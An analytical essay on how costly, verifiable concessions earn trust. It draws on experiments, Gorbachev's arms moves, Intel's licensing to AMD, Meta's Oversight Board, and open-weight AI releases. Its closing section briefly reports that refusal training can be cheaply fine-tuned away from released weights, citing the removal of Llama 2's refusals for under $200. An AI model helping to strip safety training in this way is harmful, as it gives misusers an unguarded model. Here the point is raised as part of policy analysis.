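For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a small payment worked no better than none. The averages were slightly lower, though that could be chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal weakness, and Quek's participants could see that the country had chosen 2 when it could have chosen 10. An AI company that delays a launch by a week may face the same reaction if everyone knows it could have waited six months. This could also explain why payments had so little effect in the 2016 experiments, where they were worth only 2 on the same scale.

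Reducible costs, which the country would recover by keeping its word, were the only kind that made a threat more believable at both levels. Instalments had the weakest effect, and even the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could be due to chance. People may have doubted that the country would go on paying. These results suggest that a promise such as an annual safety budget, which a company can cut the next year, would earn less trust than a deposit that a trustee returns only after the company has kept its promise.

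The first column contains much the same free threat in four wordings, yet the scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed people's answers by more than most of the costs did, so comparing scores down the columns doesn't show that tying hands is more convincing than sinking costs. Also, the experiments tested threats, whereas an AI developer usually wants to reassure people, which Yoder argues is harder.

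Statements that require no sacrifice have even less effect. Feltovich added two kinds of information to a trust game: a message from the player who would receive the money, and a record of what that player had done in an earlier decision. Seeing the record made cooperation substantially more common, but the messages had little effect.

*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* describes an experiment in which trustees who promised to behave well were more likely to do so than those who made no promise, even when the experimenters never delivered the promise to the investor. But when the same researchers ran the game without allowing promises, trustees were on average no less trustworthy. It appears that honest people were simply more inclined to promise, so a promise of this kind is some evidence of character but does not restrain the person who makes it.

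### How distrust changes the response

Sacrifices tend to work best on people who already think well of the actor. In the piano experiment, Nakayachi and Watabe compared the students who had liked the company most beforehand with those who had liked it least, each group about a quarter of the total. Whether the company had volunteered made more difference to the students who had liked it. The restaurant experiment showed the same pattern, though it was weaker for judgements of the chain's motives.

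Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, found a similar problem in two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly gestures were most likely to change the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least, so doves and hawks moved further apart after learning of the same concession. If this also happened with AI companies, a concession could increase their supporters' trust but leave their critics unmoved, and a rise in average trust would hide the growing division.

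Some of this resistance is reasonable, since a sceptic can weigh the evidence correctly and still move less than someone undecided. But a sacrifice that restrained developers make three times as often as opportunists would raise confidence that a developer is restrained from 0.9 to only about 0.96, so this arithmetic cannot explain why people who are already confident would respond most. Confident people may believe that a dishonest actor would rarely make such a gesture, while sceptics see it as an obvious trick. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated reasoning, people's tendency to accept evidence that suits what they already believe and find fault with the rest.

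People are also quicker to believe in hostility than in goodwill. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Respondents saw it as a credible sign of aggression when another country mobilised a small part of its army, but they did not see it as conciliatory when a country removed even a large part. A developer that breaks one modest promise could therefore lose trust that a much larger sacrifice would not restore.

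Political experience does not seem to remove such differences. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Sunk costs and tied hands both made threats more believable to these politicians and to the public. How believable the politicians found the threats varied with their general views on foreign policy, rather than with their military or political experience. A developer's concession might therefore convince one minister but not another, so the developer might need to know which officials it was dealing with.

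### From students to companies

None of these experiments involved an AI company, and several of their simplifications probably made trust easier to earn. The Japanese students risked at most 500 yen on a man who had left his phone and wallet behind. If governments wrongly trusted a developer that had very powerful AI, the mistake could be impossible to correct, so they would have reason to demand much stronger evidence. The developer would also face a far greater temptation to cheat than a researcher can offer a student.

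The games were also short. Fehr and Rockenbach's players met once and never learned each other's names, so reputation can't explain their behaviour. This design also excludes the patient opportunist, who earns trust in order to exploit it later, and no half-hour experiment can show whether people would recognise one. Real companies, however, have long records, and Feltovich's results suggest that people use a record when they can see one.

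Players also knew the exact stakes. Quek's participants saw the cost of each signal as a number, and Nakayachi and Watabe chose a deposit for their trust game that was worth more to a student than the most a cheat could take. Outsiders rarely have such figures for a developer. If people often ignore a cost that an experimenter has told them, they are unlikely to respond more reliably to one they have to estimate. The piano maker's offer to close its factory may be a better model for developers, because people could understand it without knowing the company's accounts.

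In the laboratory, the person who leaves the wallet also decides whether to cheat, whereas a company's managers may change between the two decisions. Those judging the company may also be organisations, such as governments, which usually decide in committees. Kertzer and co-authors found in a large experiment that groups formed stronger first impressions of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. If the same holds when governments judge a company's good faith, a developer that made a bad first impression might be unable to correct it even with a large concession.

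## States and companies that gave up advantages

Governments and companies have given up things worth far more than the wallet and phone in the Japanese experiment, and the people they hoped to reassure had years to decide whether to trust them. In the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, stopped nuclear tests and later began withdrawing tanks from eastern Europe. In the same decade, chip makers licensed their designs to competitors so that customers would feel safe relying on their chips. More recently Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave an outside board the power to overrule its decisions about users' posts.

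### Gorbachev's test moratorium

On 29 July 1985, Gorbachev, who had come to power that March, announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for five months from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The idea came from the United States. An American research centre had proposed a worldwide test ban to President Reagan in 1984, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. The State Department replied that it doubted anyone could verify a ban and that, without a fully reliable treaty, testing helped to keep the American deterrent credible. The centre then wrote to the Soviet leadership.

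The moratorium resembled a plan the American psychologist Charles Osgood published in 1962, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other side to respond. The first side chooses concessions that the other can verify and that don't leave itself defenseless. If the other side responds, the first side makes a larger concession. If the other side exploits the concession, the first side retaliates just enough to restore its earlier position. Osgood expected a distrustful opponent to see the first concession as a trick, so he wanted the concessions to continue for some time even without a response. Repeated concessions can expose a hostile state that soon stops pretending, but not one patient enough to keep pretending.

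*Time* magazine reported that Reagan's officials dismissed the moratorium as a "mere propaganda ploy". The magazine itself called the moratorium "rather self-serving". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, said in *The Nuclear Test Resolution* that the Soviet Union had stopped testing only after completing its tests for 1985. If so, Moscow gave up very little in the first five months. The moratorium also had an expiry date, and a single test would end it.

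On 5 December Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the moratorium, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve suspicions of cheating. The Soviets had refused such visits for 25 years, and Time reported that the Reagan administration suddenly began to listen. But it did not stop testing. On 19 December the White House pointed out that Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to measure an American explosion with their own instruments (Reagan Library, 1985). Each government was offering inspections that suited what it already wanted to do, with the Americans willing to let visitors measure their tests and the Soviets willing to let them confirm that there were none.

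Private scientists got further. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, describes an agreement he negotiated in May 1986 between an American environmental group and the Soviet academy to demonstrate that seismic instruments inside the Soviet Union could verify a test ban. Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on testing several times while the United States continued to test. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, almost nineteen months after it had stopped.

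The moratorium failed partly because it required little sacrifice and was reversible, and partly because the Americans wanted to go on testing. If they had accepted it as sincere, they would have come under pressure to stop. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the negotiations on verifying test limits between 1982 and 1990, argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. Better instruments would not have satisfied these opponents. An AI developer that slows down may find its competitors equally hard to convince, because if they accepted the slowdown as sincere, they would have to explain why they were not slowing down too.

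### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet forces in eastern Europe and along the Chinese border (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session*, 1988). Within two years, the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of their strength. It would disband six tank divisions and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. According to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Gorbachev called the cuts unilateral but also "an invitation to work together", much as Osgood had advised.

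Within a week, the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament in a written answer that the cuts were an important and welcome first step (Hansard, 1988). He added that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times as many. If NATO's numbers stayed the same, the Pact was giving up about a sixth of these weapons.

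Washington was slower to respond. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified records, show that the speech surprised American officials and that George Bush's incoming administration was reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway. Bush held his first summit with Gorbachev as president in December 1989. By then Moscow had let most of the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, which was stronger evidence of its intentions than any speech.

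Kydd, applying his model of reassurance to these years, argues that Gorbachev's attempts at cooperation succeeded only when they were costly signals, such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to attack or intimidate western Europe would have needed tank divisions in East Germany more than almost anything else, while a leader who only wanted to defend his country could spare some of them. A pause in nuclear testing did not affect such a plan. The cuts were also harder to undo than the pause, because Moscow would have needed a long time to rebuild a disbanded division and NATO would have seen tanks returning to Germany.

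The comparison is imperfect, however, because people who believed Gorbachev in 1988 had more evidence than those who doubted him in 1985. Between the two announcements, the superpowers had signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range nuclear missiles and allow inspectors on each other's territory, and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan. Some of the difference may therefore come from the accumulated concessions, as Osgood would have predicted, rather than from the size of the last one.

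Sceptics thought the Soviet Union was cutting its army because it was too weak to keep one so large. In the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, analysts noted that a shrinking pool of recruits was making the force hard to maintain. They calculated that Moscow would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and asked whether it would disband combat units or construction brigades. In a newspaper column, *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength*, Bertram (1988) thought that the Soviet economy needed rapid cuts in defence spending, but that the announcement also showed Gorbachev's personal authority.

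If any Soviet leader would have had to make the cuts, they were not evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. Soviet weakness can explain the total of 500,000 men, but it explains the choice of units less well, because a hostile leader short of money and recruits could have started with the construction brigades and kept his tanks in Germany. The Heritage Foundation had asked which units would go, and the answer was better evidence of Gorbachev's intentions than the total was.

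A weak opponent may also be less dangerous whatever its intentions, so the cuts could reassure NATO somewhat even if the sceptics were right. But that reassurance would last only while the Soviet Union stayed weak, and some in the West feared that Gorbachev wanted time to rebuild.

Historians still disagree about how much American pressure contributed to Soviet disarmament. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* disputes the popular view that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviets to disarm, noting that Gorbachev and two other former Soviet officials denied it. They had an obvious reason to deny it, but they also knew their own motives. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a growth of trust that he thinks changes in power alone cannot explain. These accounts are partly compatible, since economic trouble may have made Gorbachev look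 for savings while his aims determined where he made them.

### Chip makers that created their own competitors

A computer manufacturer that adopts a new processor must design circuit boards and write software for it. Changing to another chip is then expensive, so the supplier can raise the price, whatever it promised beforehand. *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* describes the same problem with a gas pipeline, where the seller can raise the price once the buyer has invested.

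Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a monopolist can gain by giving up its monopoly when customers must invest before they can use its product. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and is worth $100 to a computer manufacturer, which must first spend $30 per chip on redesigning its product. The chip maker promises a price of $60, which would leave the manufacturer with a gain of $10 per chip. But after the redesign, the manufacturer would pay up to $100. It expects the chip maker to raise the price to that level, which would leave it with a loss of $30 per chip, so it never adopts the chip.

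Now suppose the chip maker licenses a competitor to make the same chip for a fixed royalty of $20 per chip. The competitor's total cost is $60 per chip, so it will sell at about that price, and the chip maker cannot charge more without losing sales to it. The chip maker earns $20 on every chip, either as profit on its own sales or as royalties on its competitor's. The table assumes the manufacturer needs a million chips.

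| | No competitor | Licensed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Price the manufacturer expects | $100 | $60 |
| Its gain or loss per chip after redesign | −$30 | +$10 |
| Chips sold | None | 1 million |
| Chip maker's profit | $0 | $20 million |

The result depends on the royalty being fixed in advance. If the chip maker could later raise it to $60, the competitor would have to charge $100 too, and the manufacturer would have no protection. The competitor can start production later, because the manufacturer needs protection only after it has paid its setup costs. Farrell and Gallini also found that licensing is most useful when setup costs are large. When they are small, the chip maker can typically earn as much without licensing, for example by selling the first chips cheaply enough to cover the manufacturer's setup costs.

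*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) makes a similar argument about quality rather than price. In its model, a contract can specify price but not quality, which for a chip might include reliable delivery or help with faults. A lone supplier could agree to a low price and then neglect its customers, but two suppliers have to compete for orders, so customers can expect decent quality from both and will buy more. Licensing a second supplier can therefore be profitable even if it raises total production costs.

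The best-known example began when IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer, launched in 1981. IBM wanted a second source (another company making the same chip), and in 1982 Intel signed a ten-year agreement to exchange technology with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Customers could check the arrangement for themselves by ordering compatible processors from both companies. The computer sold extremely well, and Intel's design became the standard for personal computers.

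In 1985 Intel introduced a much more powerful processor, the 386, but refused to share the design with AMD. AMD had to develop its own version, which it did not bring to market until 1991. An arbitrator decided that Intel had not dealt with AMD in good faith, and in 1994 the Supreme Court of California upheld his remedy, including AMD's right to use Intel's technology in its own 386. By then Intel had sold the chip for years with little competition.

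Intel could not take back the older designs because AMD already knew how to make them. But the companies' agreement proved a poor guarantee that AMD could also make the next generation, and by 1985 so much software ran only on Intel-compatible processors that few customers could leave. Buyers most needed reassurance, and Intel most needed to give it, when they were deciding whether to adopt Intel's design. Buyers who build their products around an open AI model run the same risk, since the developer may not release its next model openly once they depend on it.

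Intel's licensing was also less voluntary than the theory implies. IBM was a powerful customer that could have chosen another company's processor. A second factory protected buyers against fires and shortages as well as high prices, and each additional seller helped to spread Intel's standard. The licence was still just as useful to a computer manufacturer that wanted a fair price and a steady supply.

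### Meta's Oversight Board

For years critics had accused Facebook of removing harmless posts and leaving dangerous ones online. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by creating a board of outsiders to hear appeals. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), the board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Fortune (2021) reported that the board normally had 90 days to decide a case and that the company then had seven days to carry out the ruling.

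The most famous early case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after his supporters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May but objected that it was indefinite, and Facebook changed it to two years.

Meta's Oversight Board can only recommend changes to the company's rules. Meta must consider the recommendations and report publicly on what it has done, but may refuse them. If identical copies of a post remain online, Meta has to apply the board's ruling to them only when it finds this technically and operationally feasible. The board judges posts by Meta's own policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression, so after losing a case Meta can change the policy that decided it.

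Other provisions protect the board's independence more firmly. Meta funds the board through a trust. The trustees, whom Meta appoints, formally appoint the board's members and may not remove them for their content decisions. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped choose the other original members, but the board now selects its own candidates. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board, so neither Meta nor the board can formally change the board's powers alone.

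Meta gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The board explained when it announced the second sum that Meta cannot take this money back and that the trust can spend it only on the board. Once paid, the money gives the board's members security, but Meta could still decline to pay more when it runs out.

The limits of the arrangement became clear on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, when Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hate speech. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to posts and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta had not consulted the board about the changes, which affected far more posts than the board could ever review.

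Aswad, McConnell and colleagues responded politely to Meta's changes in their first statement, *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, though they repeated that people outside Meta should have as much say as possible. Within days, Michael McConnell, a law professor, was blunter in a radio interview reported by Hetzner (2025) in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*. He said the change to the hate speech rules "came as a surprise to us" and, speaking for himself, that it looked like "buckling to political pressure". Zuckerberg had linked the new approach to Trump's election.

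That April the Oversight Board decided 11 cases, overruling Meta in several. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the board made 17 recommendations and complained that Meta had announced the January changes hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to assess that effect and report on it, but had no power to suspend the new rules in the meantime. One legal scholar argued in *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the board was becoming more permissive towards harmful speech, although one batch of decisions is weak evidence of a trend.

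Advice can still have an effect. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board made between 2020 and 2025. That share is respectable, but it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change to a major policy. Meta can accept most of the board's advice and still refuse the recommendations that would require it to give up the most.

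Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice before taking Community Notes abroad. In March 2026 the board published a 15,000-word opinion, which Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* summarised as a warning about significant risks to human rights. The board wanted Meta to hold the programme back in countries with conflicts or deep divisions, and to submit its criteria for choosing countries every six months. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated in June, classes the company's response as "implementing in part". Meta said it would keep the board informed, but left the form and content of the reports for later discussion.

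By September Meta was planning tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed Meta's decision to test before expanding further, but said that some of the countries had the risk factors it had warned about and that it had not yet received the first report on the criteria. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta had also suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. The board urged Meta not to treat the volunteers as a replacement for them.

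The Oversight Board's funding had also become uncertain. In the spring of 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, might stop paying after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. In May, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the board through 2028 and keep referring cases. He presented this as good news but did not give the amount. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put it at $13 million, less than a tenth of the 2022 commitment.

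The Oversight Board has continued to criticise Meta, which funds it. In October 2026 the board accused Meta of recurring failures around elections, including removing an American protest movement's Instagram account and restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva (Oversight Board, 2026). It also complained that Meta still published no figures on how well its election measures worked, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. The board's members are evidently free to speak, as the trust was meant to ensure.

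It is harder to tell whether any of this made people trust Meta. More than 1,000 people and organisations sent comments on the cases decided in April 2025, so they presumably thought the board worth addressing. But people can trust the board to judge a post fairly and still distrust Meta, which writes the rules, and the January changes gave them a reason to do so.

### What the cases have in common

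The table compares the concessions by whether others could check them, how easily the giver could reverse them, and what the giver gained.

| Concession | Could others check it? | Could the giver reverse it? | Benefit to the giver | Who believed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Largely, with seismic instruments | Yes, with one test | Good publicity and pressure on Washington | Few officials in Washington |
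| Troop and tank cuts, 1988 | Yes, by watching the units leave | Slowly and visibly | Savings in money and recruits | Britain quickly, the Bush administration later |
| Intel's licence to AMD, 1982 | Yes, by buying AMD's chips | Not for old chips, but Intel withheld the next design | A much larger market | Computer makers, who adopted the design |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Rulings yes, the reasons for policy changes less so | Past funding no, future funding and policy yes | Less blame for difficult decisions | Unclear |

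Being able to check a concession seems to have been necessary for earning trust. It does not seem to have been enough for the moratorium, which became easier to verify over time but did not win over the officials who mattered, or for the Oversight Board, whose rulings anyone can read. The cases differ more clearly in what the giver could reverse. The Soviets could resume testing, Intel could keep its next chip to itself, and Meta could change its next policy. Each had given up something real but kept control of the decision that later mattered more. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks left him less to take back, because it reduced his ability to threaten western Europe in every later dispute.

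All four concessions benefited the giver, but this mattered more to some audiences than to others. American officials cared whether Gorbachev was cutting his army because he had to, since they were trying to judge what he would do once he no longer had to. Computer makers had no reason to mind that Intel was licensing its design for profit, because the second supplier protected them whatever Intel's motive, as long as it had a current chip to sell.

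Successful sacrifices are more likely to be remembered, so these cases are not a random sample. Historians have studied Gorbachev's concessions closely because the Cold War ended soon afterwards, and people remember Intel's licence because Intel became enormous. Few remember chip makers that licensed a competitor and lost their market to it, or governments whose gestures nobody answered. This can make sacrifice look much more effective than it is. If 20 of 100 sacrifices earned trust, and historians recorded 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 failures, a reader would find 15 successes among 23 recorded cases and conclude that sacrifice works about 65% of the time rather than 20%.

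Theorists add a further bias by choosing cases that illustrate their ideas. Kydd used Gorbachev's concessions to show how his model applies, so those concessions cannot also serve as an independent test of it. A fairer test would start with a list of every unilateral concession that governments or companies announced over some period, regardless of how each one turned out.

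## Open weights

When an AI developer publishes a model's weights, it creates competitors for itself, as Intel did when it licensed its chip designs to AMD. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or sell access to it. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large model for programming and other long tasks, and seven other companies offered access to it the same day. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model can also run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, so some users will not need a supplier.

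### What a developer gives up and what it keeps

The most obvious loss is revenue. A developer that keeps its weights private sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's computers. Once other companies can host the same model, they compete with the developer on price, and it earns nothing from their sales unless its licence requires them to pay.

Meta's licence does require some of them to pay. A company that deploys Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Meta can negotiate the terms later. These customers therefore have less protection than the computer manufacturer in Farrell and Gallini's model, whose second supplier paid a royalty fixed in advance.

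The developer also loses the power to withdraw or change the model. It can retire a closed model, correct a fault in it or raise its price overnight. It can also publish a corrected version of an open model, but it cannot make anyone delete the old file. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* gives this as a reason to hold open models to stricter safety requirements. The same permanence is an advantage for a customer whose business depends on the model.

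Finally, the developer loses most of its control over how people use the model. The operator of a closed model can filter out dangerous requests and suspend the people who send them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would have to work without such filters, and it recommends that anyone who deploys the model add their own. The licence also forbids certain uses, but Lambert expects many people to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

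The developer keeps its training data, computing power and staff, so it can still build the next model. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, point out that people who download Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model from Meta, do not get everything that went into making it. They also report that one Meta data centre in Louisiana may eventually cost more than $250 billion.

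The French company Mistral showed how much these resources matter when it launched its largest model, Large 4. It offered customers a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights three weeks later. In between, it trained the model further and raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. Mistral can keep improving its own version and decide each time whether to publish the result, while people who download Large 4 have to retrain it themselves if they want to change their copy.

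### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published this email in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk. Until then, outsiders did not know that the founders expected the openness to end.

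In 2019 OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model. It sold access to the next model, GPT-3, without publishing the weights. In 2023 it would not even disclose the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. That July, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasted Meta's new openness with OpenAI's view that publishing its models was "just not wise".

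In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger one as nearly equal in reasoning to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

Meta went in the opposite direction at first. From 2023 it published several versions of its Llama models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote an open letter in favour of open-source AI, explaining that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. This was candid, and it implied that the policy might change if Meta began selling access. A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open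 source". By then, as Griffin and Wagner describe, Meta was turning to models it could keep to itself and charge for.

The first of these, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because outside companies could get only a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. According to The Next Web (2026), the real reason Meta kept the model closed was that it did not want to give away technical advances while trying to catch up.

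In August Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of open models, released Muse Glimmer and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. The following month Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 12 October it announced its most capable models yet and offered them only through its API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it released Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks this is version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta kept its August promise, but only after launching three better models (Muse Spark 1.3 and two versions of Muse Wonder).

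A company that had built its products on Llama could keep using its copies, but if it wanted a better model from Meta in the spring of 2026, it had to accept a closed one or wait. AMD was in the same position when Intel withheld the 386. Mistral's customers have little more assurance. Mistral says it is committed to releasing the world's most capable models openly, but it sets no deadline and would face no penalty if it stopped.

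### Other reasons to publish

A release is good evidence of a developer's intentions only if an untrustworthy developer would have kept the weights private. That depends largely on how much exclusive access is worth. Suppose a market leader would earn 50 from selling exclusive access to its model, and a weaker competitor would earn 5. Publishing would bring either of them 10 in new users, recruits and sales of other services. The leader would lose 40 by publishing, while the competitor would gain 5 whatever its intentions.

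Most companies that publish the weights of large models are in the weaker position. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, it compared open and closed models on software tasks that came from its own businesses and were not used to train Ergo. The table shows scores out of 100 on two of these tests.

| Model | Weights | Software engineering | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
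| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, previous generation) | Closed | 55.3 | 7.3 |
| GLM 5.3 (Zhipu, China) | Open | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4 | 7.5 |
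| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Open | 28.1 | 1.2 |

Amazon had an interest in ranking Ergo above other open models, but none in ranking it below closed ones. The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a public test of programming, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model that Amazon listed. But on very long tasks, no open model came close to the leaders, so customers who need the best performance on such work would probably not have paid much for exclusive access to an open model.

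Amazon also has a business that benefits when people use more AI, whoever made the model. It said it published Ergo because customers wanted control, which is plausible, but it also rents out the computers on which many of them will run the model. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a fast mode that runs on Amazon's own chips and produces text about five times as quickly as Amazon's standard service. An article quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) notes that Amazon optimised the model for those chips and that running it elsewhere may be difficult at first. Amazon would therefore have had good reason to publish Ergo even if it had no concern for the public.

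Mistral sells what it calls sovereign AI, systems that customers can adapt and run on their own machines without depending on a foreign supplier. Open weights are central to that offer. They also help a smaller company attract attention. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the launch as an attempt to overtake Chinese developers. Releasing the weights protects Mistral's customers, but Mistral would have done it even if it cared only about sales.

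Chinese companies have the strongest record of publishing large models. Lambert estimates that China had more than 20 open models better than the best Western one before the release of Muse Spark Open and of Beam, from the American start-up Reflection. Open weights let foreign customers use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage and that openness helps a company attract talented people. The Chinese government has also encouraged open-source AI in its national plans. Because Chinese companies and their government already have these reasons to favour open releases, a rival government learns little from them about what China would do with a model far ahead of everyone else's.

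Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta released the models to regain momentum, reassure investors and give politicians a reason to support it. Lighter regulation is a less likely motive for publishing the largest models, because the European Union's exemption for open-source AI does not cover frontier models, according to Constantin.

A leader that published its best model would give up much more, so publishing would be better evidence of restraint. But an honest leader might refuse because it feared misuse. Suppose 10% of restrained leaders and 2% of opportunists would publish their best model. An observer who starts with a 0.5 probability that a leader is restrained should raise it to 0.83 after a release, but lower it only to 0.48 after a refusal. If these guesses are roughly right, it is almost no evidence against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that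 they keep their best models closed.

### Spreading power and limiting misuse

In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg bases his case for open weights on the balance of power. He argues that relying on an enlightened absolute power has never led to safe outcomes, and that AI will be safer if many people control it. On this view, a developer that publishes its models shows that it does not intend to hoard power and makes it harder for others to do so.

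Amazon's comparison provides the best recent evidence for the second part of this claim. Ergo scored higher on Amazon's own tasks than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models. Anyone with suitable computers can now own a system that does those tasks better than the models OpenAI and Anthropic were recently selling as their best, and neither company can take it away or read what its users type. But closed models' lead on very long tasks is large enough that a closed developer could still have considerable power over everyone who relies on open models.

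The first part of the claim is weaker, because Meta published one model while keeping a better one private. Open weights also don't help people who use Meta's own assistant. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Meta's policies let it train its systems on nearly everything people say to that assistant, although Meta has added an incognito mode.

Critics reply that the developer gains goodwill while the public bears the risk. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questioned in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* whether safety work on an open model could survive even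 two days of tampering.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure applies to the model as published and is little guide to how it behaves after someone retrains it. Large 4 is also good at finding and reproducing security flaws, which is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

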